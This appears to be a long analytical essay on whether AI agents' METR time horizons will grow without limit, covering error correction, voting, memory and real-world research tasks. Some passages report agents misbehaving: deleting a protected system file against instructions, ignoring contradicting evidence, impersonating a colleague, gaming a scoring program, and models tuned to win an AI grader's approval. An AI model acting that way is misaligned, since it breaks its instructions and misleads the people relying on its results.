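A task can take a person a long time because it has many steps, like renaming a thousand files by hand, or because one step is difficult, like finding the idea for a proof. METR measures both by how long they take a person. An agent that fails at the first kind has made a slip and might succeed on another attempt, but one that fails at the second kind lacks an ability and will probably fail again.

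*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that when an AI attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if only human time mattered and runs were otherwise independent. The paper also found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 30 minutes, success would fall from 95% to 50% over that range. Differences in the abilities that tasks require explain these results better than length alone does.

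This matters for the 1/e relation because e can stand for two things. It can be the chance of a random slip, which can become very small but probably never zero, and then the horizon keeps growing only as fast as slips become rarer. Or e can be the share of steps that require an ability the agent lacks. That share could reach zero if Kokotajlo is right that the missing skills run out.

But failures due to difficulty don't guarantee that horizons will accelerate. Hilton's toy model has no random slips, so repeated runs always agree, yet the horizon can grow exponentially forever. A forecaster can infer from agreement between runs that failures come mainly from limited ability, but not whether agents will eventually run out of harder obstacles to overcome.

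Suppose it does run out, and the agent also slips. Suppose too that difficulty alone would give the agent a horizon of 16 hours, growing along the earlier 40-month curve, and that slips alone would give it a half-life of 1,000 hours, doubling every six months. If the two causes of failure are independent and difficulty follows METR's formula with b = 1, the agent's 50% horizon changes as follows.

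| Month | Horizon if only difficulty mattered | Horizon if only slips mattered | Actual 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 1,000 hours | 16 hours |
| 20 | 1,530 hours | 10,100 hours | 1,270 hours |
| 30 | 146,000 hours | 32,000 hours | 24,800 hours |
| 40 | infinite | 102,000 hours | 102,000 hours |
| 46 | infinite | 203,000 hours | 203,000 hours |

The horizon doubles about every three months at first, and about every two and a third months between months 20 and 30. After that, it doubles every six months and never becomes infinite. A forecast that extrapolated the acceleration seen through month 30 would be wrong about month 40, but nearly right about when the agent reaches 2,000 hours.

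This depends heavily on the starting point. If slips alone gave a half-life of 20 hours at month 0, they would keep the horizon below about 200 hours at month 20, and the agent would not reach 2,000 hours until about month 40. Data on shorter tasks are a poor guide to which case applies, because an agent with a slip half-life of 1,000 hours fails through slips on only 2% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in METR's original suite. A few faulty tasks would lower its score just as much.

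## Whether agents catch their own errors on long runs

A mistake ruins a task only if nobody repairs it in time. Bits in computer memory occasionally flip, but programs run normally because the hardware detects and corrects nearly all of these errors. Agents that detected and corrected their own mistakes about as reliably could have very long time horizons without getting much more accurate at single steps.

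### How checking lengthens the horizon

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability e but can always tell whether a step is right. It tries each step up to k times, so it fails at a step only if all k attempts are wrong, which happens with probability e^k. Over N steps, the expected number of failed steps is N × e^k. To keep that number down to δ, the agent needs

k = ln(N/δ)/ln(1/e)

With an error rate of 1% per step, a million steps and δ = 0.01, k is 4, and the agent completes the whole task 99% of the time. Without checking, its 50% horizon would be 69 steps. A trillion steps would need k = 7, because each additional attempt allows tasks 100 times longer. The agent rarely needs a second attempt, so retrying adds only about 1% to its work.

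Agents seldom have a perfect checker, but they can compare several of their own answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a voting rule in which a model answers the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other, and a wrong answer wins with probability

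1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | 50% horizon in steps | Success on a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 673,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 6.6 billion | 99.99% |

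Reaching a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 answers per step. Since the required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps N, the total number of answers grows as N log N, only a little faster than N.

For any fixed lead k, the horizon is still finite, but an agent can require a larger lead as a task goes on. To keep the chance of a wrong result at step n below 1/(4n²), the same model needs a lead of 4 votes at step 1,000, 7 at step one million and 10 at step one billion. The hazards then add up to less than 0.42, however long the task is. This agent therefore has an unlimited 50% horizon, which allows a total of up to 0.693. It completes tasks of any length at least 66% of the time, although its accuracy on a single attempt at a step stays at 99%.

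But this calculation rests on assumptions that real tasks rarely meet in full.

Voting on single steps requires knowing how to divide the task into small steps. A model with a 1% error rate per step gets a block of 1,000 steps entirely right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on whole blocks would take thousands of times as much computation as voting on single steps.

It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Voting makes that wrong answer even more likely to win, so the 50% horizon can't exceed about 69,000 steps for any k. This limit follows the 1/e relation from the previous section, except that e is now the rate of these steps rather than the rate of all errors.

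An imperfect checker sets a similar limit. If it passes 5% of wrong answers and the agent's error rate is 1%, about one step in 2,000 ends in an undetected error. The 50% horizon is then about 1,400 steps, no matter how often the agent retries. Several checks per answer would raise this limit, but only if the checkers don't all miss the same errors.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tried voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that write out the whole solution in one go usually succeed with five or six disks and almost never with more.

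The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each call contained a correct strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the new position. The researchers tested a sample of steps and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. In the full run, the system got every move right.

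At three seconds a move, a person would need about 870 hours to do this by hand. But a skilled person with a computer would write a short program and finish in minutes, so the task doesn't give the system an 870-hour horizon in METR's sense.

The errors were nearly, but not fully, independent. When the model answered the same 10,000 steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two of the full million steps. This happened on many more steps when the researchers accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and misformatted answers removed some of the shared errors. One step still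 took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason, even though the puzzle's moves are nearly all alike.

For ordinary work, the assumption about dividing the task is probably harder to meet. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (thinking of one), and their experiment tested only execution. They have also tried letting agents vote on how to split a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to split it. Two good engineers might divide a year-long project differently, and a vote between their plans wouldn't show whether either will work.

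Giving the model only the current state has a drawback too. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on recovering from errors in long reasoning, uses isolated steps as a baseline on the Tower of Hanoi and a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Isolation prevents a model's earlier text from interfering with its current step. But if the state it receives is already wrong, the model has no earlier text to compare it with, so a single undetected error carries into every later step.

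### How past errors cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. A model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. When models had to answer without reasoning first, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

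The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the invented answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a long series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

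Self-conditioning, in which errors in an agent's history make further errors more likely, can't explain the 15-turn limit, because that count stops at the first error. It matters more on tasks where the agent could still repair a mistake, because it lowers accuracy after the mistake, when the agent needs to recover.

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason. Instructions to recheck the running total helped much less. With these instructions, Gemma 3 models did better at first but then ran out of room because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors in the checks.

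Majority voting also brought only a small gain, although it had worked well on the Tower of Hanoi. A likely reason is that all the votes came from one model reading the same flawed history, so its errors were not independent. In the Hanoi experiment, each vote was based only on the strategy, the last move and the current position.

In another test, the models could reason and received all the words in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The longest result is 18 times the shortest, though all four models date from 2025, so the number of steps a model can complete may rise quickly from one release to another.

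Adding numbers is a very artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, such as an agent repeatedly rewording the same useless search. They caution that whether a step in such a run was correct is often a matter of opinion.

### Long runs with a short memory

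If an agent's record of its own work causes errors, a shorter record should reduce them. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao et al., 2025) tested this with an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Most such agents add every page they read and every thought to one growing text. The IterResearch agent instead rewrites a report after each action and starts the next round with only the question, the report and the result of its last action.

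The researchers trained the agent from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. As they raised the maximum number of actions from 2 to 2,048, its score rose from 3.5% to 42.5%, with a context of only 40,000 tokens. Without extra training, larger commercial models that worked this way also improved, by 12.7 to 19.2 percentage points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

These results are weaker evidence about accumulating errors than they seem. An agent can hardly find anything in two actions, so a low starting score was inevitable. A search that finds nothing does little harm beyond using up an action. The agent needs only some of its searches to succeed, so they are more like repeated attempts than steps that must all succeed.

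*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from extra steps. Agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment: what five symbols on a grid do, how a program transforms sequences of letters, or how an imaginary organism with three sets of genes inherits its traits. Human participants scored higher than the models tested, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

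When the agents could decide when to stop, instead of taking a fixed number of steps, Gemini gained about 4 points in two of the three environments. Qwen3 lost 6.44 points on the letter sequences. DeepSeek gave up early in the genetics environment, making about 12 tool calls instead of 71, and still scored slightly higher than before. Luo and colleagues report that allowing many more steps failed, which they attribute to overloaded context. Their heaviest runs averaged more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. They also describe agents that settled on an early pattern and couldn't abandon it.

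Chen's agent carried forward a short, current summary, while Luo's standard agents kept their latest 200 messages and dropped older ones. Sinha's experiments suggest that the record an agent carries does more damage than the number of steps, and both results fit that explanation. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and discovering a rule requires the agent to interpret results that may contradict its existing assumptions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to memory.

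### Where performance drops

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks to find where agents fail, either by inserting steps the agent couldn't skip or by combining several tasks into one. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks in four areas: using websites, operating a computer through commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted tasks in all four areas, and the whole study collected over 3,100 runs.

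As tasks got longer, agents' success rates declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for website tasks, and later for tasks using commands and databases. Robot tasks got much harder after even one or two extensions. Once the tasks were long enough, the two models did almost equally badly in every area except robotics.

This pattern could mean that new kinds of failure appear beyond some length, but it could also come from how the study measures length. The horizontal axis counts subtasks, and each additional subtask can require several actions. Suppose an agent gets 98% of actions right and four successive levels take 5, 10, 40 and 160 actions. Its success rates would be 90%, 82%, 45% and 4%, which looks like a sudden collapse even though the error rate per action never changes. Plotting success against the number of necessary actions would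 be a better test.

Stronger evidence for new kinds of failure comes from the content of the failed runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types, with the help of a language model whose labels agreed well with a human's on 40 runs. Four occur on short and long tasks alike:

- the agent misses a change in its surroundings, for example that a page hasn't finished loading;
- it misunderstands the instructions;
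- it makes a false assumption, for example that every database table has a certain column;
- it makes a bad plan.

The other three appear mainly on long tasks. An agent may forget a constraint that is still in its context. For example, it may delete a sensitive system file long after it was told not to modify such files. It may lose information because its record no longer fits in its memory. Or it may build on an early mistake, for example by leaving deleted records in a database table and then using that table for every later analysis.

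Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that better models alone probably won't fix these failures and that agents need better planning and memory systems. Their data can't support the first claim, because they didn't compare weaker and stronger generations of models, and two models that both fail at long tasks don't show how a much better one would do. The horizons METR measures have grown several-fold since GPT-5, so agents can probably now run longer before breaking down than they did in these experiments. The models Sinha, Meyerson, Chen and Luo tested were also from 2025 or earlier.

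### Warnings that agents ignored

An agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that could have revealed errors in 95 failed runs from public collections. In these runs, several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. An error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs (72%), something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed.

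The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but confirmed the gyms anyway. In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong. None of the responses fully removed the error. The agents typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one.

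These numbers understate how well agents correct their own errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. When an agent fixes its mistakes, the run often succeeds and so is left out. Even the failed runs include some corrections. In 11 of them, the original human annotators had blamed an earlier step than the new analysis did, and in most of those 11 the agent had repaired the earlier error before a different one made the run fail.

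There are other reasons for caution. Claude annotated the runs, and its annotations were not checked against those of human annotators. Most runs were short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group and 33 in the smaller. In 16 of the 29 runs in the smaller group, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had produced.

Still, an agent that ignores evidence it already has, rather than making a random error, may do the same on a second attempt. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 of the 95 runs, by the study's estimate. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, though nobody reran the tasks with such a judge.

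### Ten days with reviewers

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, built separate reviewers into an agent that worked for ten days to reproduce a published result about trial-and-error training of AI models. A timer woke the main agent 211 times. Each time, it read its notes, decided what to do, delegated work to other sessions, updated its notes and stopped. Its context was wiped 47 times, and it resumed from its files after each wipe.

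The agent reproduced the result with help from a human supervisor and separate review sessions. It referred 25 matters to the supervisor, who checked in once a day, and the rules left nine decisions to the supervisor. Sessions that hadn't seen the main agent's conversation reviewed its plans and evidence 30 times and found seven critical problems. One reviewer noticed that the agent could satisfy the scoring program for a new set of tasks without solving them. Another stopped a comparison that would have used a temporary dip in the control experiment as its baseline.

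Any of the seven problems could have spoiled the conclusions, so the reviews were probably essential. The number of problems they missed is unknown, and the researchers didn't repeat the ten-day run without reviewers. The agent also knew which result it was trying to reproduce, which makes mistakes easier to spot than in original research. Nijkamp and colleagues describe the project as proof that such a run is possible, not as a benchmark.

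An agent can remember a rule and still not follow it, as one small failure shows. A worker session that was supposed to watch a running job stopped too early, which could leave a machine idle. The main agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but the problem occurred again. It ended only when the software surrounding the model prevented such sessions from ending before their jobs had finished.

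### Old errors and new ones

The studies support a rough division between errors that simply have more chances to occur on long tasks and errors that require length.

| Failure | Does it require a long run? | Do repeated attempts at the step help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | No | Yes, if the attempts are independent |
| Misunderstanding, false assumption or bad plan | No | Often not, because the attempts share the mistake |
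| Later work built on an early error | No, it occurs in runs of about nine steps | Only before later steps use the error |
| Drift from the goal | No, but a long run gives it more time | Not if every attempt starts from the changed goal |
| Lost constraint | Usually | Not if every attempt lacks the constraint |
| Conflicting records | Mostly | Not if every attempt reads the same wrong record |

HORIZON lists building on an early error among the failures that appear mainly in long runs, but Wang, Wen and colleagues found it throughout their much shorter runs. It happens whenever an ordinary error goes uncorrected. They also recorded drift, which can start with a single bad decision, in 36 of their 95 runs. In a run they describe from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to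 somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Lost constraints are the clearest case of a failure that happens only on long runs, because in a short task an agent has only just read its instructions and can't run out of memory. But agents could need to solve this problem only once. If an agent keeps its constraints in a file and reads the file every time it starts, it is no more likely to lose them on the hundredth restart than on the tenth. This would support Kokotajlo's view that long tasks require a limited number of extra skills. The agent that resumed after 47 resets is some evidence for that view.

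Conflicting records are harder to resolve permanently. Nijkamp's agent kept a summary of its current state and a running journal, and needed a rule about which to believe when they disagreed. Longer projects produce more decisions that can contradict each other. With n decisions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 decisions form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500.

Suppose each pair of decisions has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a conflict that the agent misses and that ruins the project. The chance of success after n decisions is then about e^(−n²/20,000), which falls to one half at about 118 decisions. Halving the rate of missed conflicts raises that number only to about 167, and doubling the number requires cutting the rate to a quarter. If agents halved the rate at regular intervals, their horizon would still grow exponentially, but it would take twice as long to double as it would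 if errors occurred independently at each step.

Most decisions in a well-organised project don't affect each other, so this is a pessimistic case. If each decision can conflict with at most ten others, the number of risky pairs grows only in proportion to the length of the project. The hazard is then constant again, and halving the rate of missed conflicts doubles the horizon.

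## What real long projects add

Most of the experiments on accumulating errors used tasks with a known answer, such as a puzzle, a sum or a published result. Month-long projects rarely have one. Suppose a company asks an engineer to find out why customers are leaving its app and fix the problem. In the first week, she has to decide what would count as a fix. In the third, she traces the most likely cause to another team's code, and that team has its own deadlines. In the second month, her manager drops half the plan because the company has changed its prices. After she finishes, it takes another three months to see whether fewer customers leave, and her colleagues may still disagree about whether her work is the reason.

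METR's tasks leave out nearly all of this. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it can depend on sensible value judgements. No task involves another agent to work with or compete against, few require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a test made of one- or two-day jobs also omits overseeing projects that take months or years, which is a large part of a software engineer's work.

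Slow feedback delays training as well as the work itself. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. One machine can grade 1,440 attempts a day if each takes a minute to grade, but a lab that needs six months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice learns the outcome of only two successive choices a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much.

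Kwa points out in his note for METR that developers can train on any kind of task that a program can grade, so horizons measured on such tasks can overstate real-world ability. To avoid that, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which Kwa considers hard.

### Three years with or without a manager

Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean, and whether it assumes feedback from a manager. That feedback makes a large difference to the horizon. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance each week of making a mistake that ruins the project. On its own, it would finish a three-year project (about 150 working weeks) 47% of the time, and its 50% horizon would be 2.8 years. If a manager reviewed the work every week and caught nine out of ten such mistakes, the agent would finish 93% of the time, and its 50% horizon would be nearly 28 years.

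Feedback also takes human time, and a longer horizon may not reduce that time much. Kwa argues that doubling the horizon does not double how much of the work an AI automates. Even if the agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. To learn how much an agent speeds up research, METR would need to record how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves.

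### Horizons in different kinds of work

Even for short tasks, horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. He also mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so longer jobs apparently weren't harder for the AI, and Kwa does not know why.

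At the upper end of the gap METR reports, the horizon for operating a computer by sight is 100 times shorter than the software horizon. If both double steadily every four months, computer use always stays 26.6 months behind. The delay is longer if doubling times shrink as horizons grow. In the earlier example, the software horizon starts at 16 hours and becomes infinite at month 40. Suppose a second domain starts at about ten minutes and has the same doubling time as software at any given horizon length. Its first doubling takes eight months. Its horizon is still just under 15 hours at month 40 and becomes infinite around month 81.

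So even if every domain follows the same rule, agents could for a while have unlimited horizons in one domain and horizons of less than two days in another. The gap could be permanent if the second domain follows a different rule.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models fell short on both judgement tasks, which were designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluations useful. Neither task needs to take months. A person could sketch an evaluation in an afternoon, so accumulated errors or a full memory don't explain why an agent produces a useless one. This suggests that some of the abilities agents lack on long projects are also missing on short ones, and that the measured horizon doesn't reflect this because METR's older tasks rarely required those abilities.

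The results are better for the newest models. According to Newsroom America, METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design could presumably clear that bar and still not be one METR's staff would want to use. How poor the models are also depends on how many useful designs a new employee would produce. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. If people have to grade every attempt, and the graders can reasonably disagree, telling a doubling from noise takes a lot of expert time.

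### What agents do inside AI companies

AI companies can observe how agents do on work that somebody actually wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier on its researchers' sessions with coding agents to estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The classifier counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped, and in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had intervened at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

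OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents complete tasks on their own. Two success rates are enough to solve METR's formula for the horizon h and the steepness b. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations made this way, not OpenAI's figures. They assume that tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, the bands' geometric midpoints.

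| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also uses a general index of AI capability to estimate horizons on METR's scale, and these estimates are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

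If time horizons are on course to reach infinity in finite time, a constant gap would only delay that. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

The choice of 80% matters a lot here. In the table, which covers a longer period, the 80% horizon rises by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon more than doubles, with a doubling time of five months. Both horizons are calculated from the same four success rates. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, relative to where they began, so the fitted curve became flatter. The 80% figures are less reliable because they rely on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands.

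Requests too vague for anyone to carry out can produce the same flattening, as faulty benchmark tasks do. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he reports that the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the number of bad requests, and that number could change as researchers get used to giving agents vaguer instructions.

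Another reply is that the size of the gap depends on whose time is counted. METR times newcomers, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of about three to four times. On METR's internal issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Adjusting the OpenAI gap by that range would reduce it to somewhere between nearly seven times and less than two. The difference in speed could therefore explain most of the gap or only a small part of it, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grows, unless agents' tasks increasingly require knowledge that newcomers lack.

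OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents, the technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This could bias the trend in the success rate upward if researchers have learned what agents are good at, or downward if they now trust agents with harder work.

In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, success rates don't divide neatly by whether a task can be checked. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, although tests can check much of that code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, compared with 43% for building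 research infrastructure. Summaries may be easier to write than fast serving systems, or their flaws may be harder to notice. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

Naam's critics can also point to research that has sped up despite these failures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post on recursive self-improvement (RSI), Zvi reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

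The two findings are compatible. An agent that fails at one 20-minute request in five can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher notices the failures. It could even speed up research enough to shorten later doublings. But it would do so while working with people, which is different from having a long horizon of its own.

### Long projects with a check

The longest jobs that agents have done well came with a way to check the result. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The port was 535,496 lines long and took 11 days. An engineer writing 500 lines each working day would need more than four years.

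A port is close to the ideal case for an agent. The old program already does what the new one should do, so nobody has to work out what users want, and tests that the old version passes can show where the new one goes wrong. Anthropic, which develops Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so the result is not an independent test. The agents' share of the credit also depends on how closely Bun's developers steered them. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and they are a poor guide to whether the new code will be easy to maintain several years from now.

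Mathematics has supplied an even more extreme case, if Zvi's *AI #196* is right. It credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Without a checker, an agent would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing all 17.4 million correctly. With Lean, the agent can make mistakes often, because the computer rejects each faulty step and the agent tries again.

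The earlier calculations on checking covered this situation, and in them retries made horizons enormously longer with little extra work. In both cases, the check also helps locate the error. A failed test points to some part of the program, and Lean points to a particular step.

A check on the final result alone is much less helpful. The contest METR used for its expenditure horizon has a clear measure of success, training time, yet The Decoder reports that agents fell behind people as budgets grew. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contestants METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Measuring training time can reveal that an idea failed, but not which one to try next. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas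 were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

### Unlimited for some work only

Suppose an agent never fails at anything a program can check, so its horizon for purely checkable work is infinite. Suppose a real project also requires one judgement call per working week, such as which problem to tackle next, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If one wrong call ruins the project, the agent's 50% horizon is about six and a half weeks (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5), and further progress on checkable work would not extend it.

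If a person makes those decisions, the agent and the person together can handle projects of any length. But if each decision takes the person an hour, a 2,000-hour project requires 50 hours of human work and a 20,000-hour project requires 500. The human share stays at one hour in 40, however good the agent is at the rest. Many companies would gladly accept that, but the agent still wouldn't fully replace the person.

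Real judgement calls are easier to recover from than this, since people often discover that they chose badly and change course. The damage depends on how soon they find out. The engineer with the shrinking customer base loses a week if she learns within that time that her first theory was wrong, but she loses the project if she learns only after the three-month wait at the end. An agent could therefore have an unlimited horizon on some work that requires judgement, provided that it discovers bad choices early and responds to them.

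Agents might also extend their range by writing checks for work that lacks them, but this takes judgement, and agents have so far been weak at it. When METR asked models to do roughly this by designing evaluations, none of the designs was useful. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. Another AI could judge the work instead, but if training rewards an imperfect judge's approval, models can be expected to get better at winning that approval than at doing what the user wanted. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds this pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, though this is only one commentator's impression. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

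Judgement may still catch up. Evaluation design improved from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. But some who worked on the early stage of training said they developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited it with important ones. Another thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident this would last.

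On present evidence, horizons could become unlimited in practice for work where a program catches each error soon after it happens, but remain finite where wrong choices take months to discover. People also get such choices wrong. If skilled people made the right choice each week only 85% of the time, their own 50% horizon would be a little over four weeks, compared with six and a half for the agent. The agent's human-relative horizon would be infinite, even though it failed most projects longer than two months.

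## Whether measured time horizons are accelerating, and why

If time horizons will become infinite by a fixed date, their doubling times must eventually start to shrink. METR's published doubling times have become shorter. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated its estimates. The table gives confidence intervals where METR published them.

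| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, estimates that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling every 3.6 months.

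Superexponential growth would produce this pattern of shorter doubling times in more recent periods, but so would exponential growth that switched to a faster constant rate in 2024.

The estimates for individual models don't show a steady acceleration. In the next table, the first three rows use Time Horizon 1.1, and the last row uses the figures in Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

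| From | To | Change in 50% horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 27 months |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 2.6 months |
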